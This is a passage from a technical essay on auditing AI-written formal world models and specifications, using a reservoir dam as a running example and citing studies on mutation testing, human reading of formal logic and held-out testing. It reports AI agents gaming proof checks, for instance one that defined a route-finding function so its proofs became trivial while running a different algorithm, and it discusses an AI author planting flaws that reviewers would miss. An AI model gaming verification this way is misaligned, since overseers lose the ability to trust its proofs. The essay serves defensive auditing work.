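One conflict of the last kind concerned Base64, a common way of writing data as text. One specification required the program to accept "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the character table, which includes "=". People had reviewed both specifications and missed the conflict. Once the agent had unfolded the definitions, its proof took one line.

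This kind of evidence revealed 38 confirmed defects in nine of the 43 collections, most of them mistranslated definitions or missing conditions. The repairs needed checking too. A second AI auditor rejected the first repairs to four specifications because they still failed for very large inputs. Ye and colleagues then proved that the final versions held for the reference code, which is a stronger check than showing that the old counterexample no longer worked.

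The method also applies to world models if the auditor asks for a course of events instead of an implementation. For example, an AI agent could try to prove that no storm satisfies all the model's rules. This also gives an honest agent something to report when it can't complete a proof, so it has less reason to slip in an assumption, as the agent in Philipp's project did. But a specification can be satisfiable and still have the wrong meaning, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

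An auditor should also list every axiom a proof depends on, meaning every statement the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has a command that does this. Vero's grader rejected 368 results at this step, mostly because agents had used a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

One agent got past the axiom check by defining a route-finding function as whatever answer satisfies the specification, which made every proof about it trivial. It also attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run instead, and the output matched the reference on all 20,440 test graphs. The grader now rejects that construction. An audit of a world model should likewise check that the simulator runs the same version that appears in the proof.

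### Facts that ought to hold

A consistent model can still be plainly wrong. The auditor can write down simple facts that ought to follow from it, such as "more rain never lowers the water", and use the verifier to try to prove them. Meanwhile, another program looks for a counterexample, a specific set of values for which the fact fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' program tries whole numbers from −10 to 10, short lists and other small cases. This search is crude, but a single counterexample shows that the fact does not hold in the model.

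Formal languages have traps that such facts can expose. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Suppose a model records the distance from the water up to the crest of the dam in whole centimetres, and the specification requires that this distance never fall below zero. With flaw A, the water would reach 1,081 cm if the dam were tall enough to hold it, 81 cm above the actual crest at 1,000 cm. Lean computes 1,000 − 1,081 as 0, so the specification holds, as it would in any flood.

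Two audits show how common such errors are in formal statements that people have published as correct. The statements are mathematics problems and program specifications, so the error rates don't apply to world models. But an AI system that writes a world model in Lean is probably prone to the same kinds of mistake.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. The checkers reported 4,833 findings, and 398 of them came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Half of those were unproved axioms, all in one collection, and 79 were counterexamples. Most of the other findings were warnings, such as one about a division where nothing ruled out a zero divisor. The totals count some problems several times because the audit covered 13 versions of the five collections.

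Such errors can make a prover look weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the defective problems and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. An auditor who can't prove an obvious fact about a world model should suspect the model as well as the prover.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, the second audit, found its 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER, a collection of 161. CLEVER's makers reviewed each finding and accepted them all. Forty-eight of the faults were mistakes in writing Lean, most commonly writing "P and Q" to mean "if P, then Q". In a river model, that mistake would turn "if there is a storm, the gate is open" into "there is a storm and the gate is open", so the model would have a storm at all times.

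The audit exposed most of the errors by having AI agents write their own specifications from the English descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the reference specifications. When the agents instead tried to prove programs correct against the reference specifications, they noticed only about half of the errors. The strongest agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, produced verified programs for 34 of the 81 flawed entries (80 specifications and one helper function). It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries where the error made the specification too weak, and on 21 of the other 64. A successful proof is therefore poor evidence that a specification is right, and it is especially poor at ruling out mistakes that make the proof easier.

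Equivalence proofs can also mislead, because if no program can satisfy either of two specifications, the two are provably equivalent, however different their meanings. The audit found this too, so an auditor should check that each specification is satisfiable before comparing them.

### Altering the model on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether a proof depends on the details it should. A program makes a small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a line, and reruns the verifier on the altered version, called a mutant. If the proof still passes, the specification may be too weak to detect the change.

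In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) built a tool that does this for Dafny with 40 kinds of alteration, and ran it on 794 programs. They examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand and found only five weak specifications, partly because many mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, a change may affect a value that nothing uses later. No specification could distinguish such a mutant from the original.

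Silva and colleagues reduce the amount of reading by requiring an input on which the mutant and the original give different results. One of their examples computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that a climber can reach the top. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so the proof still passed when the tool replaced the whole program with "return 0". For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a climber who can reach up 1 unit at a time, the original adds 462 rungs and the mutant adds none.

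A published collection wrongly labeled this specification "strong", meaning that it allows only one result for each input. Among the collection's single-method programs with that label, Silva and colleagues proved 70.2% of the specifications weak.

These terms apply differently to world models. A specification that allows several results is usually a defect when it describes a program, but in a world model it may be a deliberate over-approximation. A rule that allows only one outcome deserves more suspicion. For example, "The gate opens at once" is false because the gate takes time to open.

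The auditor should also choose changes that make conditions in the model more dangerous, then see whether the safety proof fails. A milder storm should leave the proof intact, so a mutant that survives for that reason is no cause for concern. Suppose the reservoir model had a function for melting snow, but the AI system had not connected it to the river. Doubling the snowmelt would then leave the proof intact, and the auditor would know to investigate.

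### What a valid model may still get wrong

Djaffal and colleagues measured how much mechanical checks reveal about AI-written world models. They prepared 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments, 9 simple games, 11 open-ended situations and 14 situations where local customs matter. They used the toy environments, whose models were written by hand, to test the scoring. For the other 34 scenarios, five language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) turned plain-language descriptions into formal models with players, states, actions, chance and hidden information. The researchers analysed 410 of these formal models, all first attempts.

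The mechanical audit tested whether each model ran and whether its states, actions, probabilities and endings fitted together. A second program then compared the model's structure with a reference, ignoring differences in names and order.

| Scenarios | Models that passed the mechanical audit | Mean structural F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 134 of 135 | 0.366 |
| Open-ended situations | 104 of 135 | 0.432 |
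| Situations with local customs | 125 of 140 | 0.553 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines two measures. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference justifies. The formula is

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose a reference has 10 possible moves, and an AI-written model has 40, including 8 of those 10. The model's coverage is 0.8, its precision is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.32. A model can't get a high F1 by including everything, or by including only one move that is almost certainly correct.

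In the games, each model had a hand-written reference. Despite the 28 exact matches, the median F1 was just 0.178, so the typical valid model did even worse than the mean suggests. (The other two rows use looser references, lists of features that a model should have, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the games.)

The usual error in the games was adding things. In one bidding game, the reference had two bids and the description ruled out inventing more. Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four bids and 101 states, which passed the audit but scored 0.038. All 27 of its game models passed, but it had the lowest mean F1 of the five, at 0.171.

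In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models made the opposite error and left out much of what belonged. Most of what they included was correct, with precision between 0.77 and 0.86, but their coverage was only between 0.21 and 0.38. The fifth, Claude Opus 5, again added things that didn't belong.

Omissions are usually worse for a safety proof, because an over-approximation may include extra behavior but must not leave out any real behavior. Invented actions are dangerous too if the controller's plan relies on them. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how either kind of error affects planning.

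All 135 game models, including the one that had failed the mechanical audit, passed an automatic checklist of things each model should contain or avoid. A model can include all the right elements and still connect them wrongly. Given two versions of a workplace complaint scenario that differed only in location, Llama 3.3 wrote one model in which punishment was two steps from the evidence and another in which it came at the end of a 16-state chain.

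The low F1 scores overstate the problem somewhat. Two people can model the same game correctly at different levels of detail, and that difference lowers the score. Three of the ten hand-written toy models scored only 0.68 to 0.78, which Djaffal and colleagues attribute to finer branching than in the reference. This explanation doesn't quite fit, because those three lost points mainly on coverage, whereas extra branches should reduce precision. The comparison stops after three moves, so it can miss later differences. The researchers switched off the language models' reasoning for the games, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

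Djaffal and colleagues have designed a human evaluation in which people mark the features that a model must include, may include or must not include, but they have not yet run it. So it is unclear how many of the 106 valid but inexact game models are wrong and how many are merely different, though the bidding game shows that some are wrong. The audit passed nearly all of them, so it could not have distinguished the two groups.

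### Both reservoir flaws pass

The reservoir model runs, and it contains no probabilities whose sums need checking. A reckless controller can cause a flood in the model. The model's assumptions are consistent in both seasons, whether the gauge is working or offline, because in each of the four cases some storm satisfies them all. The safety proof is correct within the model, so no search will find a counterexample.

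For mutation testing, the auditor keeps the controller's water levels as they are and changes the model:

| Change to the model | Highest peak in the altered model | Does the proof still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate releases 119 m³/s instead of 120 | 9.95 m | Yes, thanks to the safety margin |
| Gate releases 100 m³/s | 10.16 m | No |
| Gate stays shut for the first hour | 10.38 m | No |
| Code no longer checks whether the gauge is online | 11.02 m | No |

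Every serious change breaks the proof, which is a good result by the usual standard. The tool therefore counts the last two changes as successes, even though the last is exactly the repair that flaw B needs and the one before it goes halfway to repairing flaw A. An auditor learns more by reading the table for what the proof depends on. The dam is safe only if the gate opens quickly and the inflow limit is right when the gauge is offline, and both conditions need evidence from outside the model.

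Checking simple facts could catch flaw B. If the auditor claims that a wet-season storm can always bring more water than a dry-season one, a computer will test the claim with the gauge working and not working, and find the counterexample at once. If the auditor tests the claim only with a working gauge, it passes. Catching flaw A requires a fact such as "the gate lets nothing through for two hours". The model would fail that test immediately, but somebody has to know about the gate to write the test.

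## Reading the model

Someone who knows how the reservoir's gate works can spot a flaw that every mechanical check has missed. But people make many errors when they read formal text, so an auditor needs a procedure for reading and some idea of how much a careful reader is likely to miss.

### How to review a written model

The first job is to list the model's assumptions. Some are plain numbers, such as the height of the dam's crest. Others lie in the form of a calculation. The reservoir model computes the rise of the water in a storm as

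(inflow − 120) × 3 × 0.0036

and no line of it says that the gate opens at once. The assumption is in the brackets, because the formula subtracts the gate's 120 cubic metres a second for all 3 hours of the storm. So the auditor has to ask of every term when it applies, as well as whether its value is right.

Next, the auditor traces each assumption to a source outside the model:

| Assumption in the model | Source | What the auditor finds |
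|---|---|---|
| The crest is at 10 m | Survey drawings | They agree |
| The gate releases 120 m³/s throughout a storm | Maker's manual | True of an open gate, but opening takes 2 hours |
| Storms last 3 hours at most | River records | They agree, but go back only 20 years |
| With the gauge offline, inflow is 300 m³/s at most | None | Nobody can say where the number comes from |

The second row is flaw A, and the fourth is a good reason to suspect flaw B. If the AI author supplied the references, the auditor should open the documents, since the AI may have misread or invented them. If a source is unclear, asking whoever wrote it helps. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 research papers into Lean for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. When a published theorem seemed to lack a condition, they wrote to the mathematicians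 who had proved it.

Definitions are best read before rules, because a rule's meaning depends on the definitions it uses. Nikhil Garg, who uses AI agents to translate economics papers into Lean, gives an example in *EconCSLib* (2026). One theorem states that a certain error is convex, and the Lean version expresses this with the library function `JensenConvex`. A reader can easily see that the two statements match if `JensenConvex` defines convexity, but has to open the library to check that it does. In the reservoir model, "season" needs the same check. If the code takes the season from the calendar, the first big storm of the wet season may arrive in a week that the model still counts as dry.

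The auditor can skip the proofs, which the kernel checks, but not the definitions that the model and the specification depend on. Garg's library has almost a million lines. Its workflow gathers the statements that a person should check into one short file per paper. The job is larger than these files suggest, because the statements rely on definitions in the shared part of the library, which no human has validated.

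Then come the edge cases, which the auditor works out by hand: zero, the largest allowed value, a value exactly at a limit, and every combination of switches. The function for the largest inflow has two switches and therefore four cases:

| | Gauge online | Gauge offline |
|---|---|---|
| Dry season | 300 | 300 |
| Wet season | 400 | 300 |

A broken gauge can't make the river smaller, so the last number should be 400. Filling in the table takes a minute and exposes flaw B, which is easy to miss when reading the four lines of code.

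Professional mathematicians miss edge cases too. One of the published theorems that Browning and colleagues translated gives a positive number an upper limit that is a multiple of the logarithm of a certain size. If that size is 1, the logarithm is 0, so the limit is also 0, which is impossible for a positive number. The theorem needs the size to be at least 2, a condition missing from the paper.

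Before running the model, the auditor should write down what it ought to predict or, better still, have someone who knows the reservoir do so without having seen the code. Suppose the water stands at 8.0 m in the dry season and the worst possible storm begins. The engineer who runs the gate knows that it will still be letting nothing through an hour later, so all 300 cubic metres a second flowing in will stay in the reservoir and raise the water to 9.08 m. The model gives 8.65 m, which might well have looked fine to the engineer if they had seen it before making their own prediction.

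Omissions are the hardest errors to see because there is no faulty line to find. In *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers examined 100 AI-written program specifications that had already passed tests and AI judges. The reviewers found errors in 10, and every one was a missing limit on the inputs, such as a range of values. The equivalent in a world model would be a braking formula that holds only on dry roads but is written without that condition.

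One remedy is to read in the other direction, from the source to the model. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) splits both the source text and the formal statement into parts and pairs them up. If the source states that *x* lies between 0 and 1, but the formal statement requires only that *x* is above 0, the condition "*x* is below 1" is left unpaired, which shows that it is missing from the formal statement. An AI model does the pairing in this system, but a person could also do it by hand. The reservoir's auditor would look in the code for the counterpart of each sentence in the operating manual.

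Pairing can't reveal what both the model and its sources omit. If neither the manual nor the model mentions driftwood, comparing them won't show that driftwood could jam the gate. To find such gaps, the auditor needs people who have worked at the dam. It seems best to ask them what can go wrong before they see the model, because it might draw their attention to what it already contains.

### How well people read formal statements

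Nobody seems to have measured how well this whole procedure works, but several experiments have tested the skill it depends on most, which is working out what a formal text allows.

They mostly used temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic adds quantities and time limits, so it can express "between seconds 10 and 20, the speed stays below 5 metres a second". Engineers use such languages to write specifications for robots, and often describe the results as easy for humans to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from the preceding decade that made this kind of claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

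Siu and colleagues therefore ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification that limited the blue team's possible plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue. A winning plan had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who stood still. There were three possible answers:

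- The specification is valid, because every plan it allows wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because it allows a plan that loses.

Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, which is better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers. But it is slightly worse than approving everything without reading it, which would score about 50% because half the specifications in the pool were valid.

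They also erred in the dangerous direction, as they were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A specification is valid only if all its plans win, so finding one winning plan proves very little. An auditor who checks only that a model behaves sensibly in one ordinary storm makes the same mistake.

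Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. The people who had it were very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. With 13 people this is not a firm result, but it should worry anyone who plans to rely on an expert's confidence.

A second team, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), which again included Siu, tried to improve on this result in *STL*. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game and offered only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. A control group only judged the specifications. Two other groups also had to "show their work" by moving a piece around the map. They had to produce three routes that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one route that met it and lost before answering "invalid". A program told one of these groups whether its routes met the specification.

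| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the exercise is useless. There were about 15 people in each group after Hurley and colleagues had excluded those who gave up, and individual scores varied a lot, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 10 percentage points. Still, the exercise took about twice as long, and even 67% is far too low for a safety review. (The overall figure of 65% isn't an improvement on the earlier 45% either, because the first experiment offered three answers and the second only two.)

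In the group without feedback, a third of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely than the others to have produced routes that met it. They could follow the rules well enough to find three winning routes, and then took those as a reason to approve. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is a much better way to read a safety specification, because a single route that meets the specification and still gets the robot caught shows that the specification is invalid, however many winning routes there are.

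The approval bias found in the first experiment did not clearly appear in the second, where people were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment, so the size of the bias remains uncertain.

Training doesn't remove the difficulty. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study how people misread linear temporal logic, a simpler relative, after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing it at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed. Over two years, they questioned three classes of students on an applied logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who already knew the logic. The questions involved translating English into logic, translating logic into English, or judging whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

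One question asks whether the formula "Red" holds when a red light is off in the first state but on in all later ones. The answer is no, because a formula without a time operator refers only to the first state. A reader who adds "eventually" will say yes. Readers repeatedly made this kind of error, leaving out or adding "always" or "eventually". They can also misread "until". In everyday English, "the gate stays shut until the water reaches 9 m" can be true in a year when the water never gets there. In linear temporal logic it is false, because "until" requires the second event to happen.

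Most errors arose in translating English into logic. Auditors mostly read formulas rather than write them, so they are less likely to make such errors. But an auditor who corrects a formula can make the same kind of error, so somebody else should review the correction.

Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with Z, an older specification language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, trained readers tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the text. A variable called `gate_open` in a world model can lead readers to do the same, because they picture a gate. An auditor could read the model once with neutral names such as `p` and `q`, although nobody has tested whether this helps.

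It is unclear how far these results carry over to a real audit. The participants were mostly novices, had a few minutes per case, and were new to the grid game. A professional auditor has more time and better tools, but even a small world model is many times longer than the longest specification in the first experiment, which had 49 symbols.

### What careful reviewers missed

Browning and colleagues had ten months rather than a few minutes. They wrote their 50 theorem statements by hand, and experienced Lean users then reviewed each one in depth, looking for wrong edge cases, missing conditions and misreadings of the paper. The team then ran three AI audits on the files and checked the findings themselves. For 32 papers, the audits found no mathematically significant problems. For 7, the paper itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, that its theorem needed to be true. For the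 remaining 11, the Lean statement was wrong despite the review.

Experts writing in their own field, working from an exact source, still left mistakes in at least 22% of the statements after review. The team fixed these mistakes before publishing the collection, known as AnnalsChallenge. By October 2026 nobody had found any more, and others had submitted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. A proof shows that a statement is true, but not that it matches the one in the paper.

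Research mathematics is harder to state than the behaviour of a gate, so the 22% figure is not a forecast for world models. But the mathematicians had the advantage of working from journal theorems, which are worded much more precisely than a dam's operating manual.

Larger collections also need regular corrections. On 2 October 2026, FormalConjectures, which consists mainly of open problems in Lean, held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, according to Browning and colleagues. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, but the error rate could be higher or lower, because one statement may need several fixes, one fix may cover several statements, and unnoticed errors aren't counted.

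Reviewing is hard partly because reviewers don't agree on what an error is. Zhao and colleagues rechecked 150 formal statements that experts had labelled consistent with their English originals. They used a stricter rule, which required the formal version to restate the text, allowing only differences that a reader could immediately see didn't change the meaning. Only 94 passed. Of the rest, 36 were equivalent to the text, but showing this took an argument, and 12 depended on a reading or assumption that the text didn't state. An expert could reasonably have accepted most of those. The other 8 were not equivalent to the text.

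One of the 8 concerns two ways of rearranging a set of objects. In the original, the two never move the same object. In the Lean version, each object is moved by exactly one of them. Another condition is that doing both rearrangements leaves every object where it started. No two rearrangements can meet both conditions, so the Lean theorem, which the experts had approved, is vacuous.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people judged whether Lean statements were faithful to textbook mathematics. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. In one disagreement, the textbook stated a property that the Lean version didn't mention because the object's type already guaranteed it. One reviewer counted the property as stated and two did not. An audit team should settle such questions before it starts, because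 otherwise its error count will depend on who reviews the model.

### Estimating the errors that remain

A review that finds 12 errors may have missed others. Wang and colleagues provide data for estimating how many, because they checked the same material in two ways. An AI pipeline had written Lean specifications for programming problems. Each specification stated the condition for a correct answer twice, once in a form suited to proofs and once as a program that could test answers. One check was an attempt to prove that the two versions agree on every valid input. In the other, one of the researchers with Lean experience compared each specification with the problem's English description, without help from any AI model.

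In a set of 300 problems, the two checks found 14 specification errors:

| Found by | Errors |
|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Review and proof attempts | 3 |
| Proof attempts only | 2 |

The proofs could not detect the 9 errors that only review found. If the AI system makes the same mistake about the problem in both versions, the versions agree and the proof succeeds.

One of the 2 errors the reviewer missed came from how Lean groups a formula. The line looked right because people naturally read it as "for every *i* below *n*, A holds exactly when B does". Lean reads it as "for every *i*, (if *i* is below *n*, then A) exactly when B". Whenever *i* is not below *n*, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must hold there too. As a result, the specification rejected every possible answer.

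A method called capture-recapture turns such counts into an estimate of the total. Biologists use it to count fish. For example, they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 and find marks on 10. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, probably a fifth of all the fish do, so the lake holds about 500.

Errors work the same way. Proof attempts found 5 errors, and the review had caught 3 of these, or 60%. If the review caught 60% of all errors, then the 12 it found are 60% of the total, and the total is 20. In general,

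*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each method found and *m* is the number that both found. Here that gives 12 × 5 / 3 = 20. Since 14 errors are known, about 6 remain.

The formula requires both methods to cover the same items, and Wang and colleagues met this requirement by applying both to all 300 problems. An auditor using the formula should also leave the errors in place until both passes are finished, because the second pass can't find an error that someone has already fixed.

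The estimate is still rough. It would be 30 if the two methods had shared 2 errors instead of 3, and 15 if they had shared 4.

A worse problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that an error's chance of being caught by one method is unrelated to whether the other catches it. The proofs could only find disagreements between the two versions of a condition, so the 60% is the reviewer's catch rate for disagreements. The catch rate for shared misunderstandings is unknown. If it was also 60%, the 9 shared misunderstandings that the review found imply 15 in all, with 6 unfound. If a reviewer tends to misunderstand the same things as the AI author, the rate may have been only 30%, which would imply 30 in all, with 21 unfound.

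Two reviewers of the same kind are a poor substitute for two different methods, because people working from the same checklist tend to notice and overlook the same things. In the separate review of 100 specifications, 20 went to both reviewers, who agreed on every one and found the same 2 errors. The formula gives an estimated total of 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 errors in those 20, which implies that none were missed. That may be true, but the estimate would be the same if both reviewers had overlooked other errors.

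Capture-recapture can help estimate how many mistakes an honest author made, but it can't estimate the number of planted flaws, because an AI system that plants a flaw can choose one that neither method is likely to find. The counts would be 12, 5 and 3 whether the specifications contained no such flaws or 50 of them.

### Aids for the reader

Designers have proposed many tools to make formal text easier to check, and ARIA wants to build more. Researchers have tested only a few with human readers, and the results were disappointing.

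Translating a specification into plain English may not help people check it more accurately. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, each specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols are not the main obstacle. A reader who understands every word of "eventually, within 10 steps, reach the flag" must still work out all the plans it permits.

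That English text was a fixed, symbol-by-symbol translation. Garg's system uses an AI model for a freer back-translation from Lean code into ordinary mathematics. The model sees only the code, so it can't use the original paper to fill gaps. A screen then shows the original statement, the Lean code and the back-translation side by side, with buttons for recording a verdict.

This is a sensible design, but people have made little use of the screen, and Garg reports no measurement of whether it helps them. A translator may also trust a name and turn `JensenConvex` into "convex" without checking the definition. In Garg's project, the same kind of AI agent writes the Lean code and judges the translation, and Garg points out that the two may share a misunderstanding. If the author might have planted a flaw, the back-translation should at least come from a different model.

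Zhao and colleagues found that an AI judge caught 78% of inconsistent formal statements when it had to pair the parts of each statement with the parts of its source, compared with 64% when it judged each statement as a whole. Whether human reviewers would gain as much is unknown.

There is even less evidence for diagrams. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 software requirements into logic and explain which words of the requirement each part of the formula expressed. They also discuss a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. A timeline might well help with "until", since it can show whether the second event has to happen. But they judged only the formulas and did not test the explanations or timelines on the intended non-expert users.

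Worked scenarios brought no clear gain in the experiment where people produced routes. The scenarios people chose may be part of the reason, because three successes are weak grounds for approval. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could instead show the reader edge cases, such as plans that only just meet the specification. For the reservoir, an edge case would be the storm that brings the water closest to the crest, drawn hour by hour with the gate's position marked. An engineer might then notice that the gate is open in the first hour. Hurley and colleagues also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in formal methods.

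The way the question is asked may also matter. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one they are given. An auditor could do this with several versions of a doubtful rule, for example one in which the gate opens at once and another in which it takes 2 hours. This has not been tested either.

A more radical approach is to find the right formula without requiring people to read it. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example sequences of events as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, and a program uses the answers to choose between candidate formulas. The program identified the right formula for every target in its benchmark, with few questions. This shows that correct answers are enough to find the formula,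 but the benchmark didn't measure how often people would answer correctly. The examples and questions are also limited to events that the program's vocabulary can describe, so none will involve driftwood if the program has no word for it.

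## Testing the model against the world

The auditor gives the model a recorded starting state and the actions that followed, then compares its predictions with what happened. Someone reading the model can catch flaw A only if they already know that the gate is slow, but this test can reveal it without that knowledge because the delay shows in the water level every time the gate opens.

### Data the author never saw

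A model can match the records it was built from and still be wrong about situations they don't cover. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar computer games whose rules an AI agent has to work out by playing. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had agents write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had seen so far, and plan with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. But *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) cites an analysis of 160 recorded attempts at such games, in which some agents finished an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones.

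The auditor should therefore keep some records away from the model's author. For the reservoir, these should be whole storms, or preferably whole years, rather than random hours, because anyone can guess the water level at 3 o'clock from the levels at 2 and 4. Public river records may also have been in the AI system's training data. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) avoided this problem by using a board game whose description was published after the training data ended, and checked that the AI system could not give the rules when asked.

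Held-out data becomes a less reliable test once it has been used to choose a model. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a system that runs several candidate programs on held-out recordings of a game and keeps the best predictor. This is a sensible way to choose a program, but the winner's score is partly due to luck, so an auditor needs to test it on recordings that weren't used to choose it.

### One step or many

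In a one-step test, the model starts each step from the observed state. In a many-step test, it starts once and then builds on its own predictions. Here are both for a harmless storm that brings 200 cubic metres a second for 3 hours, starting at 7.0 m:

| Hour | Observed level | One-step prediction | Error | Many-step prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.72 m | 7.29 m | 0.43 m | 7.29 m | 0.43 m |
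| 2 | 8.44 m | 8.01 m | 0.43 m | 7.58 m | 0.86 m |
| 3 | 8.73 m | 8.73 m | 0 | 7.86 m | 0.86 m |

The one-step errors help with diagnosis. The model is wrong for two hours and then right, so the auditor should look for something at the dam that takes two hours. The many-step errors matter more for safety, because the controller plans for the whole storm. They also reveal small errors that are always in the same direction. An error of 1 cm an hour could be mistaken for waves on the gauge, but it adds up to 24 cm in a day.

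The auditor should give the model the measured river flow in these tests, not the forecast made at the time. Otherwise a bad weather forecast will look like a flaw in the model of the dam.

A model that errs at random in 5% of its steps has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, by the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* compares a language model that predicts one step at a time with programs that an AI system wrote once and then ran. In three small invented worlds, the programs were exact in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while the step-by-step predictor made at least one error in every run.

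This is an advantage of code, though the AI system had the rules of those worlds in plain language. The result also depended on a capable author. When a small, weak language model wrote the programs, they all passed the automatic checks, even though each had at least one wrong branch.

### Testing stated uncertainty

Some models also give a probability for each outcome. When a model gives a 20% chance of a storm, a storm should occur about one time in five. A model that meets this standard at every probability is calibrated. A calibrated model can still be useless. If a fifth of all days are stormy, a model that gives a 20% chance every day is calibrated, but it doesn't help the dam's operator predict which days will be stormy.

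*MLE-World* (2026) presents a language model that predicts the results of machine-learning programs without running them. The paper sorts the model's predictions for unfamiliar programs into five groups by stated confidence, and the more confident groups were right more often. That helps an auditor decide which predictions to check, but it doesn't show that the model is calibrated. A model that is right 40% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and 60% of the time when it claims 99%, would show the same pattern.

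An over-approximation usually gives a range without probabilities, so it needs a different test. If the model allows the gate between zero and three hours to open, a single opening that clearly takes longer refutes it. Openings within the range are consistent with the model but can't show that the range is wide enough.

### What a good average can hide

Aguilar Martín shows that an excellent score can mean little. The example is a small chess-like board game with one extra rule, that the player with more pieces wins if nobody has won after 100 moves. An AI system, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the game as a program from a description and about 40 games of random play. A planner, a program that looks ahead through possible moves, then used the AI-written program to play against an opponent that had the true rules.

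In one version of the experiment, the description left out the extra rule. Nine of the 20 programs still predicted every move in their sample correctly, because the rule had not decided any of those games. Counting a draw as half a win, they then scored 34.5%, while a planner with the true rules scored 49.9%. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed the check and scored 47.1%.

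To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that was correct except for that rule. It scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% with the rule included. A program without the rule agrees with the true game on at least 98% of the positions its planner visits, but the remaining positions decide games while barely affecting the average.

The effect did not appear in small games with complete descriptions. For noughts and crosses, Aguilar Martín checked an AI-written program in all 5,478 positions that can arise and found no error that could affect play. A test that covers every possible state is a proof, but the reservoir has too many states for such a test. An auditor can still cover every combination of its switches.

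*Agent2World* (2025) reports a similar result on a benchmark of 18 simulated environments. AI-written models from different methods predicted the next state with almost the same accuracy (0.917 and 0.914 in the environments with discrete actions), but some were much more useful for planning.

Scoring each type of event separately often reveals errors that an overall average hides. *WorldLLM* (2025) does this for a language model that predicts what happens in a text game. The right outcome was among the model's top three guesses 82% of the time when the player went to stand somewhere, and every time when the player picked up one object. It was never among them when the player picked up a second object or grew a plant. A test set of mostly easy events would give this model a high average. For the reservoir, the auditor should report the errors separately for each season, both with the gauge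 working and with it offline, and always give the largest error as well as the mean.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a flaw affects a share *p* of the situations that the tests sample. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Flaw appears in | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
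|---|---|---|---|---|
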